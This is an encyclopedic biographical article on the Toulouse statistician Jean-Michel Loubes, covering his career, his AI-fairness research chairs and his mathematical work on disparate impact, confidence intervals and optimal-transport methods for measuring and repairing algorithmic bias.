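# Jean-Michel Loubes: Toulouse statistician and researcher on AI fairness and regulation

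## Career: from a Toulouse doctorate to Inria

Jean-Michel Loubes is a French mathematician who studies how to measure and reduce bias in artificial intelligence, and how an outside examiner can detect it. He trained in theoretical statistics, became a professor at the University of Toulouse III in 2007, and is now a research director at Inria, France's national research institute for digital science and technology. For roughly the first fifteen years of his career, he studied estimation, the theory of how much can be learned from a finite number of noisy observations about whatever produced them. He turned to fairness in about 2017 and then moved towards AI regulation.

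The step is a short one, because many of the systems that worry regulators are learning algorithms, whose decision rules nobody writes out. The developers supply training data, a large set of past cases with known outcomes (for example, loan applicants and whether each one repaid), and the program adjusts its internal parameters until its predictions match those outcomes as closely as possible. A bank then applies the resulting rule to new applicants. The procedure relies on the old cases being a good sample of the new ones.

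In *Robust and Fair Artificial Intelligence*, slides for a Franco-German meeting in Würzburg, Loubes (2019) described three situations in which that assumption fails. The sample may be biased, which is the problem of fairness. The rule may be applied to a population unlike the one that supplied the data, which is the problem of robustness. Or some of the information in the sample may have to be removed or hidden, which is the problem of privacy. In this view, discrimination by an algorithm is partly a question about samples and distributions, which statisticians have tools to study. Those tools cannot determine which characteristic should not count. Loubes left that choice to the practitioner, on legal, ethical or technical grounds, and he has spent much of his later career finding lawyers and economists to work with.

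### Doctorate and first posts

Loubes studied from 1995 to 1999 at the École normale supérieure in Cachan, one of the selective state schools that train French researchers and teachers, and took his master's degree at the University of Paris VII. In 1998 he passed the *agrégation* in mathematics, the competitive examination for teachers. These dates come from *My research*, the career summary on his website. He then wrote his doctorate in applied mathematics, "Adaptive M-estimation", at Toulouse III between 1998 and 2001. His summary lists only Sara van de Geer as his supervisor, while BCAM, a mathematics center in Bilbao where he has lectured, lists her and Michel Ledoux as co-directors. Ledoux had been a full professor at Toulouse since 1991, according to Academia Europaea's *Michel Ledoux*. Van de Geer wrote a standard book on empirical processes, the mathematics of how sample averages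 fluctuate around their true values.

M-estimation is a general recipe for fitting. The statistician picks a loss, a number that grows as a candidate function fits an observation worse, and then chooses the candidate with the smallest average loss over the sample. Least squares, the usual way of drawing a line through scattered points, is the most familiar case. Minimizing the loss alone is dangerous when the candidates are very flexible, because the winner will follow the noise as well as the signal, so statisticians add a penalty for complexity. A short paper that Loubes (2007), in *ℓ1 sparsity and applications in estimation*, published six years after the thesis shows the idea in compact form. For measurements $y_i$ taken at points $t_i$, the estimate is

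$$\hat f_n = \arg\min_f \left\{ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |y_i - f(t_i)|^2 + 2\lambda_n^2 \sum_{j=1}^{n} |\alpha_j| \right\}$$

where the $\alpha_j$ are the coefficients that build $f$ out of a fixed set of simple functions. The first term measures misfit. The second is the penalty, and $\lambda_n^2$ sets its weight.

That weight is hard to choose. If it is too small, the estimate fits noise, and if it is too large, it flattens out real features. For many penalties the best value depends on how smooth the true function is, which the statistician does not know. An *adaptive* estimator converges at the best possible rate without prior knowledge of the smoothness. Loubes proved that a penalty on the absolute values of the coefficients gives an adaptive estimator. It suffices to take $\lambda_n^2$ proportional to $\sqrt{\log n / n}$, which depends only on the number of observations, $n$. The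 squared error then falls like $n^{-2s/(2s+1)}$, where $s$ is the smoothness. Leaving constants aside, the same choice of $\lambda_n$ with a thousand observations gives a squared error of about 0.01 when $s$ is 1 and about 0.004 when $s$ is 2.

The 2007 paper extends the result, with an extra logarithmic factor, to density estimation and to inverse problems, where one observes the function only after an operator has blurred it. It builds on a 2002 article by Loubes and van de Geer. This work does not concern fairness, but developers also train neural networks by minimizing an average loss, often with a penalty. Loubes would later want similar theorems about bias, establishing what such a procedure can achieve from $n$ observations.

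Loubes took a permanent research post at the CNRS, the French national research organization, in 2002. He worked at the University of Paris-Sud in Orsay until 2005, then at Montpellier II until 2007. In 2006 he obtained the *habilitation*, the French qualification for supervising doctorates, and the following year he returned to Toulouse III as professor of statistics.

### Professor in Toulouse

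His laboratory there is the Institut de Mathématiques de Toulouse (IMT). Within a year of arriving he was running its statistics and probability team, and administrative posts followed one another from then on. Loubes (2025) lists them on his homepage:

| Years | Duty |
|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | Director of the statistics and probability team, and member of IMT's directorate |
| 2010–2016 | Head of AMIES for the Occitanie region |
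| 2016–2020 | Member of the National Council of Universities, section 26 (applied mathematics) |
| 2019–2023 | Deputy president of Toulouse III, in charge of innovation for industry |
| 2019–2024 | Head of the second-year master's program in mathematics and applications |
| 2019– | Member of the scientific committee of ANITI, the Toulouse AI institute |
| 2020–2024 | Member of the scientific committee of the CNRS's mathematics institute |
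| 2024– | Member of AFNOR and CEN-CENELEC work on AI standards |

Loubes helped found AMIES, a CNRS network that connects mathematicians with firms. He covered Toulouse, Montpellier, Pau and Perpignan for the network and was one of its national experts on machine learning and data science. As deputy president, he continued this work for a whole university.

Loubes's list of his doctoral students, kept under *Students*, starts in 2005, while he was still at the CNRS, and includes people who went on to university posts in Lyon, Nantes, Beijing, Havana, Medellín and Costa Rica. It also includes Jérémie Bureau, who worked with the company Helileo from 2009 to 2012 under a CIFRE contract, in which a firm employs the student and the state pays part of the cost. Loubes was therefore supervising research inside companies well before he wrote about auditing commercial algorithms.

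### The Fair and Robust Learning chair

France's national AI plan created four interdisciplinary institutes. Toulouse obtained one of them in 2019, the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute (ANITI). ANITI works mainly through chairs, which are multi-year grants for senior researchers to gather colleagues, doctoral students and visitors. Loubes received one of the first chairs shortly after publishing a 2018 article, with the statistician Philippe Besse and others, on whether everyday AI can be ethical. The chair's name varies slightly between documents but is usually shortened to "Fair and Robust Learning".

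In its July project list, ANITI (2019) placed the chair in two of its three programs. One concerned the social acceptability of AI. The other concerned AI functions that an authority could certify for use in autonomous, safety-critical systems, and it included a project on certification in civil aeronautics. The pairing makes sense in Toulouse, a center of the aircraft industry. An engineer who wants to put a component into an airliner has to show in advance that it will stay within stated limits, which takes more than good results in a few trials.

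The chair applied a comparable demand to fairness. Researchers had by then proposed many definitions of a fair algorithm and many methods for producing one, but few of the methods had strong theoretical guarantees, which ANITI presents as a requirement for certifying fair behavior. An experiment can show that a correction reduced bias on one set of data, while a theorem can bound how far the bias measured on a sample is likely to be from the bias in the population, or how much a correction will reduce accuracy. Loubes and the Valladolid statistician Eustasio del Barrio, among others, proved bounds of the first kind for a particular measure of bias. These results provide only part of what certification requires, because each theorem covers one measure under stated assumptions, and someone still has to decide that the measure is the right one.

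The project also planned to remove bias by adding constraints to the learning process. This is mathematically close to the penalized M-estimator, but it penalizes the influence of variables such as sex or age instead of complexity. By removing a known bias and watching how a program's behavior changed, the researchers also expected to learn something about why the program decided as it did and whether it was robust.

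Two senior colleagues joined Loubes. Mathieu Serrurier, a computer scientist at the Toulouse laboratory IRIT, worked on causality and deep learning, and Béatrice Laurent, a statistician at INSA Toulouse and IMT, worked on statistical tests. Several organisations funded the doctoral students. ANITI funded Alberto González-Sanz, whom Loubes supervised with del Barrio. An *école normale supérieure* funded Clément Bénesse, whom he supervised with the mathematician Fabrice Gamboa, and the École Polytechnique funded Lucas De Lara, whom he supervised with Laurent Risser and Nicholas Asher. The manufacturer Liebherr employed William Todo, whom Laurent co-supervised, under another CIFRE contract. In *Can I trust my algorithm?*, which presented the work in November 2023, Loubes and Risser (2023) also listed Louis Béthune as a member of the chair and the lawyer Jessica Eynard as a collaborator.

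### TRIAL, a chair with lawyers and economists

ANITI opened a call for a second round of chairs in February 2023 and received 51 proposals. Under ANITI's terms, the chairs would run for four years from 2024, the year the government renewed the institute as an "AI cluster". A new format, the synergy chair, allowed up to four principal investigators from different disciplines to share one project, modelled on the European Research Council's synergy grants. The jury awarded only three synergy chairs.

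One went to TRIAL (Trust and Responsibility in Artificial Intelligence). ANITI's *Doctoral Contract Offer* (2026) lists its directors as Loubes for mathematics, Jérôme Bolte for optimization, Alex Smolin for economics and Eynard for law. Bolte and Smolin belong to the Toulouse School of Economics, and Bolte had held his own chair, on large-scale optimization, in the first round.

*Trust and Loyalty of AI's based decisions* (Loubes, 2023), a one-page research summary from the year of the call, reads like an early statement of the same program. Loubes started from the public demands that spring for a moratorium on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and from the AI Act and two liability proposals then in preparation in Brussels. He set out four tasks, which were to evaluate whether AI systems are loyal and lawful, refine audit methods, improve the algorithms themselves, and develop algorithms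 that put citizens' welfare first. The ultimate aim was an "ecosystem of trust" based on economic self-regulation and respect for the law.

That is a wider ambition than the first chair's. It is also riskier in one respect, because TRIAL must connect its theorems to legal duties and firms' incentives, whereas the first chair could succeed by proving theorems. The economists' part in the project matters a good deal because self-regulation works only where a firm loses more by cheating than by complying. ANITI likewise describes the regulation, audit and improvement of AI as an unprecedented scientific challenge that no single discipline can meet, and treats the AI Act as a first step.

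The legal research covers compliance with the AI Act, the liability of algorithm operators, the protection of fundamental rights against automated decisions, and the relation between technical standards and legal norms. In mid-2026 the chair was still recruiting for a doctoral contract in law from October 2026 to September 2029, whose holder would work under both lawyers and AI researchers. Toulouse Capitole University's *TRIAL* lists Eynard as the university's participant and ANITI as the main funder.

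TRIAL also took over the work of an individual ANITI chair after 2025, as François Bachoc records in *Uncertainty Quantification for Physical and Artificial Intelligence systems*. Bachoc, a Toulouse mathematician, held the €350,000 chair, which covered the uncertainty of predictions from physical models and AI systems. He moved to the University of Lille, and the chair ended early.

### Inria and the status of Regalia

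Loubes moved to Inria between November 2023 and January 2025, after his deputy presidency had ended and as several of his other duties were ending. In November 2023 he still listed only the Institut de Mathématiques de Toulouse (IMT) and ANITI as his affiliations. His homepage, dated January 18, 2025, describes him as a research director at Inria on leave from his professorship. It also lists his continuing affiliation with IMT and an associate position at the Toulouse School of Economics. IMT's *Publications* include a 2026 machine learning paper by David Rodríguez-Vítores, Clément Lalanne and Loubes.

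As of late 2026, his main roles are research director at Inria and co-director of TRIAL. ANITI's June 2026 offer confirms both. His homepage also lists his work on standards and a project he leads on AI regulation, funded by the ANR, France's agency for competitive research grants.

It also names him as scientific lead of Regalia, Inria's project on auditing and regulating algorithms, but the evidence conflicts. Regalia was certainly active in the spring of 2025, when Loubes, Rottembourg and Sourial (2025) presented a case study under its name in *Audit de biais algorithmiques*. However, its entry in the national register of research units, RNSR's *REGALIA Régulation de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2025), which the register's staff last updated on November 3, 2025, marks the unit "Fermée" (closed). The entry gives 2025 as the year of creation, places the unit under Inria's center at the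 University of Bordeaux, and lists Loubes as the contact.

The homepage still listed Regalia in November 2026, but the page is dated before the register's update, so the mention may be old. Rogue Scholar's *REGALIA*, a 2026 directory entry that places the project in Bordeaux under Inria, doesn't give its status. The register is the more recent evidence and suggests that Regalia has closed, but it gives no closing date, reason or successor. An institute can remove a unit from an administrative list after either ending its work or reorganizing it, so it is unclear whether Regalia continues in another form.

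## What makes an algorithm unfair: definitions, law and causes

In December 2018, Loubes and three colleagues published an article on everyday AI in *Statistique et société*, a journal of the French Statistical Society. They examined how well French and European law protects people from discriminatory algorithms. They found that the law forbids discrimination but gives no way to measure it when a whole group is at a disadvantage. Much of Loubes's later work tries to develop ways to measure it.

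### The 2018 article

Philippe Besse, the first author, was then a professor of statistics at the University of Toulouse and the engineering school INSA, and a colleague of Loubes at IMT. Loubes's other co-authors were Aurélien Garivier, a statistician at the École normale supérieure in Lyon, and Céline Castets-Renard, a law professor at Toulouse Capitole University. Besse, Castets-Renard and Loubes also worked on a private report on predictive policing for the French government. Loubes lists it on his research page, *Fairness & Robustness in Machine Learning*.

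*L'IA du quotidien peut-elle être éthique ?* (Besse, Castets-Renard and colleagues, 2018) starts from the French penal code, which sets a penalty of three years in prison and a €45,000 fine for refusing someone a job, a good or a service because of sex, origin, age or another listed characteristic. The victim has to prove both the discrimination and the intention behind it, but a program has no intentions. French courts do accept evidence from "testing", in which an employer receives two CVs that differ in only one detail, such as the applicant's name.

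A French act of May 2008 covers indirect discrimination, where a rule looks neutral but puts some people at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by necessary and appropriate means. A learning algorithm can easily fit that description. But the act sets no threshold for the disadvantage and no method for calculating it. *Can Everyday AI be Ethical?*, the English text of the article by Besse, Castets-Renard and colleagues, omits this act and describes French law as covering individual discrimination only, so the French version is the better guide.

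European data protection law (the GDPR) restricts the use of sensitive data, such as religion or ethnic origin, in fully automated decisions. The four colleagues doubted that this would prevent bias, because shopping habits, location and opinions on social networks can reveal the same facts indirectly.

A government-commissioned report by the mathematician Cédric Villani had just called for a "discrimination impact assessment". Besse and his co-authors replied that statisticians would first have to supply a measure of group bias, then tools to detect it and, where possible, correct it. Correction makes predictions less accurate, so the statistician has to control both error and discrimination. The researchers also wanted people to know how often an algorithm is wrong. French pollsters must publish their margins of error, but no law placed a similar duty on users of learning algorithms.

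### Parity, equal error rates and the 0.8 line

Loubes and Risser call an algorithm unfair if its decisions are based wholly or partly on a variable that should not play a decisive role. To measure this, let $A$ be the sensitive attribute, with $A=0$ for the disadvantaged group and $A=1$ for the other. Let $\hat Y=1$ be a favorable decision, such as a loan, and $Y=1$ a good outcome, such as repayment.

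Statistical parity requires the decision to be independent of $A$. For a yes-or-no decision this means equal approval rates:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1)$$

Disparate impact expresses the distance from parity as a ratio:

$$DI=\frac{P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0)}{P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1)}$$

A ratio of 1 means parity. In *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020) trace the usual threshold of 0.8 to the "four-fifths rule", which California's Fair Employment Practice Commission introduced in 1971. US federal hiring guidelines also contain the rule, but French law has no equivalent. The threshold is a convention, not a mathematical result. A ratio below 0.8 is evidence of discrimination but does not settle the case, since the employer can argue that the business needed its selection criteria.

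Equality of odds looks at mistakes instead. It requires the decision to be independent of $A$ among people with the same true outcome:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=i,A=0)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=i,A=1),\qquad i=0,1$$

In the loan example, good borrowers must have the same chance of approval in both groups, and so must bad borrowers.

These two requirements can conflict even when predictions are perfect. Suppose 60% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants will repay, and a bank predicts who they are without error and approves exactly those applicants. Error rates are zero in both groups, so equality of odds holds, but the disparate impact is 0.40/0.60, or 0.67, which is below the 0.8 threshold. If the bank instead approved half of each group to reach parity, it would have to approve at least ten out of every hundred women who apply despite knowing they will default, and refuse at least ten out of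 every hundred men despite knowing they would repay.

del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020), in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*, show that the conflict is general. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the repayment rates of the two groups. If equality of odds holds, both groups share one approval rate $t$ for good borrowers and one rate $f$ for bad borrowers, and a line of algebra gives

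$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0)-P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1)=(p_0-p_1)(t-f)$$

The right-hand side is zero only if the groups repay at the same rate or if $t=f$. In the second case the bank approves good and bad borrowers equally often, which is no better than choosing at random.

A similar conflict underlay the well-known dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend had received high scores much more often than white defendants who did not reoffend. The vendor, Northpointe, answered that the distribution of scores and the overall error rate, 30 to 40%, were similar for both groups. According to Besse and colleagues, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova then showed that a score that is fair in the ways Northpointe had checked will unavoidably produce unequal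 rates of false alarms when the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ. Besse and colleagues added that an error rate of 40% largely discredits the product under any definition of fairness.

### Why Loubes measures parity

Loubes presents both definitions in his talks, but most of his own work concerns parity, and the 2020 survey calls disparate impact "our preferred index". One practical advantage is that the ratio needs only the decisions and the sensitive attribute, while equality of odds also needs the true outcomes, and a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Parity also extends naturally from approval rates to whole distributions of scores, and his repair methods use this extension.

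Del Barrio and colleagues mainly argue that the choice between parity and equality of odds depends on how the bias arose. They consider parity suitable when the applicant's recorded characteristics are a distorted version of fair characteristics that nobody observes, and the outcome depends only on the fair ones. When past decisions distorted the outcome itself, they recommend equality of odds, especially where reliable records of the true outcome exist. If the records are the biased decisions, a model can have equal error rates against them and still reproduce the bias.

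Critics object that parity ignores real differences between groups. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives a hiring example in which 40% of the women and 30% of the men are qualified. The classifier rejects half of the qualified women, but parity does not detect this. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had made a broader case against parity in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), arguing that an employer could satisfy it by choosing unqualified members of the disadvantaged group, and later cite their failures as a reason to stop hiring from that group. Parity for a group also does not guarantee parity for its subgroups.

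Loubes and his co-authors concede that some differences arise naturally and may be acceptable, and that anyone can reach parity by changing the decisions about people picked at random. They argue that the difference should be measured anyway, and they propose a weaker minimum standard, that a model's disparate impact should at least not be lower than the disparate impact already present in the data. The perfect predictor in the loan example passes, since both ratios are 0.67. An algorithm that lowered the ratio from 0.67 to 0.5 would fail, and real differences between the groups would not justify the drop.

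This is a good defense of parity as a measure, but parity remains contestable as a target because someone has to decide how much of a recorded difference is legitimate. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) presents plain parity alongside conditional statistical parity, which compares only people who share the same legitimate features. The conditional version resembles the French exception for legitimate aims, and someone still has to decide which features are legitimate. The case for plain parity is stronger when representation is itself the goal. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) proves that parity is the same thing as selecting each group in proportion to its share of the population.

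### Why a ratio needs a confidence interval

If an employer hires 8 of 20 women and 10 of 20 men, the disparate impact is 0.8. If it hires one fewer woman, the ratio drops to 0.7, below the 0.8 threshold. A ratio from a sample is an estimate, but many fairness studies report it without saying how much chance could have affected it.

Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning*, supplied the missing margin of error. The estimate $T_n$ combines four simple proportions, namely the share of people in each group and the share who both belong to the group and receive a favorable decision. By the central limit theorem, these proportions have approximately normal errors in a large sample. The ratio is a smooth function of them, so near the true value one can replace it by a straight-line approximation, a standard technique known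 as the delta method, and its errors are then approximately normal too. The result is a 95% interval

$$T_n\pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

with an explicit formula for $\sigma$. To halve the width of the interval one needs four times as many people.

They applied it to three standard datasets. *Adult* comes from the 1994 US census and records who earned more than $50,000 a year. *German Credit* covers bank loans, and the third contains COMPAS scores for 7,214 offenders.

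| Decision and sensitive attribute | Disparate impact | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| *Adult*, actual incomes, by sex | 0.36 | 0.34–0.39 |
| *Adult*, logistic regression, by sex | 0.25 | 0.21–0.30 |
| *Adult*, logistic regression without the sex variable | 0.27 | 0.23–0.31 |
| *German Credit*, loans, by origin | 0.77 | 0.68–0.87 |
| COMPAS scores, by ethnic origin | 0.71 | 0.68–0.74 |

For *German Credit*, the estimate of 0.77 is below the 0.8 threshold, but the interval reaches 0.87, so Besse and colleagues concluded that the data do not establish discrimination by the bank. That is right if the accuser has to prove a ratio below 0.8. But the formal test in the same paper puts the burden on the bank, since it presumes disparate impact until the data rule it out, and the bank could not prove a ratio above 0.8 either. The law has to settle who bears the burden of proof. The interval also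 excludes 1, so the two groups did fare differently. For COMPAS, Besse and colleagues describe the discrimination as low, which is odd, because the whole interval is below 0.8.

People outside Toulouse have also used the method. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) presents it and notes that resampling the data can serve the same purpose.

The *Adult* rows also show that hiding the sensitive attribute hardly helps. Without the sex variable, the ratio for logistic regression rose from 0.25 to 0.27, well within the margin of error, because the algorithm can infer sex from the other variables. In their 2020 survey, Besse and colleagues tried other intuitive approaches on the same data. Training on equal numbers of men and women changed little. They also switched each person's recorded sex and ran the model again, much as paired CVs are used to test employers,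 but this failed to reveal the bias. Even a model built to pass this test, by giving each person the better of the two results, barely improved the disparate impact.

### How training itself can add bias

Some of a model's bias comes from its data, which may leave out a group or accurately reflect an unequal society. But in the *Adult* experiment the ratio was 0.36 for the actual incomes and 0.25 for the predictions, so the algorithm made the disparity worse. According to the survey, this was partly because the models misclassified high earners more often than low earners, especially among women. In 2023 Loubes and Risser listed sources of bias "beyond bias in the data" as a topic for the TRIAL chair.

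Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, offer a mathematical account. The team, which also included Jérôme Bolte and Loubes, studied gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. It starts from arbitrary parameters $\theta$ and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the average loss fastest. With a majority $A=1$ and a minority $A=0$, the loss splits into two parts:

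$$L(\theta)=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i:A_i=1}\ell(f_\theta(X_i),Y_i)}_{L_1(\theta)}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i:A_i=0}\ell(f_\theta(X_i),Y_i)}_{L_0(\theta)}$$

If the minority supplies 3% of the examples, $L_0$ contains 3% of the terms and usually has little influence on the direction of each step, so training begins by fitting the majority. The authors use the term *stereotypical* predictor for the point where training on $L_1$ alone would settle, as it would if the minority did not exist. A *representative* predictor is a point where training on the full loss $L$ would settle.

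Their main theorem pairs each stereotypical predictor with exactly one representative predictor and bounds the distance between them by $4\tau/\delta$. Here $\tau$ limits the slope and curvature of the minority's loss, and $\delta$ is the least curvature of the majority's loss near the points where its slope is zero. The two predictors get closer as the minority's contribution shrinks. The small difference between them contains what the model can learn about the minority, but gradient descent crosses it slowly because the slopes there are so slight. A second theorem shows that a training step also improves the fit to the majority everywhere outside small balls around the stereotypical predictors.

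For a path that runs into a stereotypical predictor, the extra time needed to shrink the remaining distance to a fraction $\epsilon$ of its initial value is at least

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda}\log\frac1\epsilon$$

where $\Lambda$ is an upper bound on the curvature of the full loss. In the paper's one-parameter example with a step size of 0.01, covering 99% of the distance takes about 460 steps.

The image experiment measured the delay. The researchers removed cars from a set of car and truck photographs until cars made up about 3% of it. They trained ResNet-18, a standard network, first on the trucks alone and then on all the images. Over 30 runs, the network needed an average of 469 further epochs (passes through the data), with a standard deviation of 9.4, to reach the representative predictor. Its parameters had moved by only 0.6% of their overall size.

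That start was deliberately unfavorable. From an ordinary random start, the network passed 99% overall accuracy after about 100 epochs and 99% accuracy on the cars after about 140, a delay of about 40 epochs instead of several hundred. The relative delay was much larger on *Adult*, where the minority was high-earning women, 3% of the training set. Accuracy on this group took about five times as long to reach 90% as overall accuracy did. A developer who stops training when overall accuracy looks good will therefore stop too early for these women, which fits the survey's finding that models fail to identify them.

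The theorems need fairly strong assumptions: the loss must be smooth, the minority's contribution to it must be small, and the majority's loss must curve in every direction near its stationary points. Large networks often have flat directions, in which the parameters change but the predictions do not. The authors point out that adding a slight penalty on the parameters almost always removes this difficulty, but they ran their main experiments without one. The bound on extra time applies only to "unlucky" paths that meet a stereotypical predictor exactly. It also follows from a general limit on how fast gradient descent can move, so the evidence that the minority plays a special role comes from the pairing theorem and the experiments.

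Bachoc and colleagues recommend larger networks and longer training, but warn that large networks can also learn spurious correlations. Their results also give reason for caution about longer training. As they trained XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, for longer on *Adult*, accuracy on high-earning women rose from 55% to 85% in the training data. On new data, it rose from 53% to 60% early on and then stopped improving.

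## Optimal transport as a measure of bias and a way to repair it

Disparate impact depends on where the decision-maker sets the cutoff. Suppose three women apply for a loan and score 2, 4 and 6, while three men score 4, 6 and 8. If the bank approves everyone with at least 4 points, the disparate impact is 0.67. A cutoff of 6 gives 0.5, and a cutoff of 8 gives 0. Comparing the full distributions of women's and men's scores avoids this problem. Loubes already knew a way to do this from his earlier work on averaging distributions, which did not concern fairness.

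### From distorted copies to barycenters

In that earlier work, a statistician observes several distributions, assumes that each is a distorted copy of one unknown shape, the template, and tries to recover it. Averaging the curves point by point works badly, because the average of two bell curves far apart has two humps and resembles neither.

Optimal transport averages positions instead of heights. It treats each distribution as a pile of sand and looks for the cheapest way to reshape one pile into the other. The squared Wasserstein distance is the lowest possible average of the squared movements:

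$$W_2^2(\mu,\nu)=\min_{X\sim\mu,\;Y\sim\nu}E\|X-Y\|^2$$

The minimum runs over all ways of pairing the points of $\mu$ with those of $\nu$. In the loan example, the optimal plan pairs the scores in order, 2 with 4, 4 with 6 and 6 with 8. Each score moves by 2, so the squared distance is 4. A plan that left the shared scores 4 and 6 alone and moved the 2 to 8 would have an average squared move of 36/3, or 12, because squaring penalizes long moves.

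The Wasserstein barycenter is the distribution with the smallest average squared distance to the given ones. Here it is 3, 5, 7, at a squared distance of 1 from each group. Each person's score moves by one point, and their rank within the group stays the same. For any scores on a line, each quantile of the barycenter, such as the median, is the weighted average of the same quantile in the groups.

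In more complicated spaces it is not obvious that a barycenter exists. Martial Agueh and Guillaume Carlier had proved that one does for finitely many distributions in Euclidean space. In *Existence and Consistency of Wasserstein Barycenters* (2015; journal publication 2017), Le Gouic and Loubes covered infinite collections and a much larger class of spaces. The usual compactness argument fails there, so they approximated the collection by finite ones and proved that the barycenters of the approximations lead to a barycenter of the whole. *On the geometry of Wasserstein barycenter I* (2024) calls this the best published existence result known and extends it to some spaces without compactness.

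The same argument proves consistency, meaning that the barycenter of the samples approaches the true barycenter as the samples grow, provided the true one is unique. Fairness research needs this result because nobody observes the full distribution of women's or men's scores. Le Gouic and Loubes also noted that the barycenter is a suitable estimate of the template when the distortions are centered, meaning that they cancel out on average. One can therefore treat women's and men's scores as two distorted copies of a single distribution, which the barycenter estimates.

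### Central limit theorems and a test of fairness

A distance calculated from a sample needs a margin of error, just as disparate impact does. Loubes worked on this with Eustasio del Barrio, his main collaborator on optimal transport. del Barrio and Loubes (2017), in *Central Limit Theorems for empirical transportation cost in general dimension*, published in the *Annals of Probability* in 2019, proved that

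$$\sqrt n\,\bigl(W_2^2(P_n,Q)-E\,W_2^2(P_n,Q)\bigr)\to N\bigl(0,\sigma^2(P,Q)\bigr)$$

where $P_n$ is the distribution of a sample of $n$ observations from $P$. The theorem holds in any number of dimensions, for distributions with a positive density inside their range and slightly more than four finite moments.

The proof bounds how much the transport cost changes when a new draw replaces one observation. The old transport plan can be reused for the new sample at a slightly higher cost, so the change is small and the variance is at most a constant divided by $n$. The two mathematicians then showed that the cost fluctuates almost exactly like an average over the observations, to which the central limit theorem applies.

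The formula describes fluctuations around the expected sample distance, $E\,W_2^2(P_n,Q)$, not the true distance. In many dimensions a sample leaves gaps, which keep the expected sample distance well above 0 even if the two distributions are identical. For a uniform distribution on an eight-dimensional cube, the true distance from the distribution to itself is 0, but the expected squared distance from a sample falls only like $n^{-1/4}$. With 10,000 observations that is about 0.1, leaving constants aside, while the random fluctuations are smaller than about 0.01. A confidence interval built from the theorem would therefore be narrow and miss the true distance.

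Scores on a line mostly escape this problem. del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2018), in *A Central Limit Theorem for L_p transportation cost with applications to Fairness*, gave conditions under which the true distance can serve as the center, and normal distributions satisfy them. They also supplied an estimate $\hat\sigma$ of the standard deviation, which makes a test possible. The test starts from the presumption that the two groups' score distributions are at least $\Delta_0$ apart. With $n$ people in one group and $m$ in the other, it rejects that presumption, and so finds the algorithm acceptably fair, if

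$$W_p^p(F_n,G_m)<\Delta_0^p-z_{1-\alpha}\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}$$

Here $F_n$ and $G_m$ are the two samples, $p$ is the power to which the distance moved is raised (2 in the examples above), and $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the standard normal quantile, 1.64 for a 5% risk of wrongly clearing an algorithm exactly at the threshold. The burden of proof therefore falls on the algorithm's owner, as in the test for disparate impact.

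In simulations with two normal distributions, a threshold of 1 and samples of 200, the test found the distance to be below the threshold in 93% of cases when the true distance was 0.7, but in only 27% when it was 0.9. Raising the latter figure to 94% took samples of 2,000. A fair algorithm with few users could easily fail the test for lack of data.

The normal approximation breaks down when the two distributions are exactly equal, so the test can establish that they are close but not that they are equal. The test also requires a choice of $\Delta_0$. On the *Adult* income data, del Barrio and colleagues found that the disparate impact of a logistic regression reached 0.8 once the squared distance fell below 0.00225. This gives a rough equivalent of the familiar 0.8 threshold, but only for one model on one dataset.

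del Barrio, González-Sanz and Loubes (2021), in *Central Limit Theorems for General Transportation Costs*, later extended the theorem from squared distance to a large class of other costs.

### Repairing the data

If distance between the groups measures the bias, then moving the groups together removes it. In *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018), del Barrio, Fabrice Gamboa, Loubes and Paula Gordaliza, a doctoral student who worked in both Toulouse and Valladolid, developed this idea into a repair method. They presented it in 2019 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Their method changes the data rather than the classifier, because many companies cannot rebuild their models or would find being required to do so too intrusive.

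They began by asking how well anyone could guess the sensitive attribute $A$ from the data. The best achievable error, averaged over the two groups, is

$$\tfrac12\bigl(1-d_{TV}(\mu_0,\mu_1)\bigr)$$

where the total variation distance $d_{TV}$ is the share of each distribution that does not overlap with the other. In the loan example two of the three scores overlap, so $d_{TV}$ is 1/3 and the best guesser is wrong a third of the time. If the distributions coincide, guessing is no better than tossing a coin, and every classifier that uses only these data satisfies statistical parity. After the women and the men have both moved to 3, 5, 7, any cutoff approves the same share of each.

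Michael Feldman and others had proposed such a repair in 2015, one variable at a time. The 2018 paper treated all the variables together and gave a reason for choosing the barycenter as the common destination, since any shared distribution would produce parity. Its Theorem 4.3 bounds the accuracy lost by the best possible classifier:

$$\text{extra error}\;\le\;2\sqrt2\,K\Bigl(\sum_{s=0,1}\pi_s\,W_2^2(\mu_s,\nu)\Bigr)^{1/2}$$

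The weights $\pi_s$ are the groups' shares of the population, $\nu$ is the common distribution to which the groups are moved, and $K$ limits how fast the chance of a good outcome changes with the data. The barycenter is defined as the $\nu$ that minimizes the sum. In the example the sum is 1, so if one extra point changes the chance of repayment by at most 5 percentage points, repair adds at most about 14 percentage points of error. This bound is loose, and del Barrio and colleagues acknowledged that minimizing an upper bound only offers guidance.

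When the prediction is a number, such as an income or a grade, the accuracy lost by requiring parity can be calculated exactly. In 2023 Loubes and Risser presented the barycenter as the distribution of the optimal fair predictor, a result that goes back to 2020 work by Le Gouic, Loubes and Philippe Rigollet. If the best possible predictions were 2, 4 and 6 for one group and 4, 6 and 8 for another of equal size, parity would add 1 to the average squared error.

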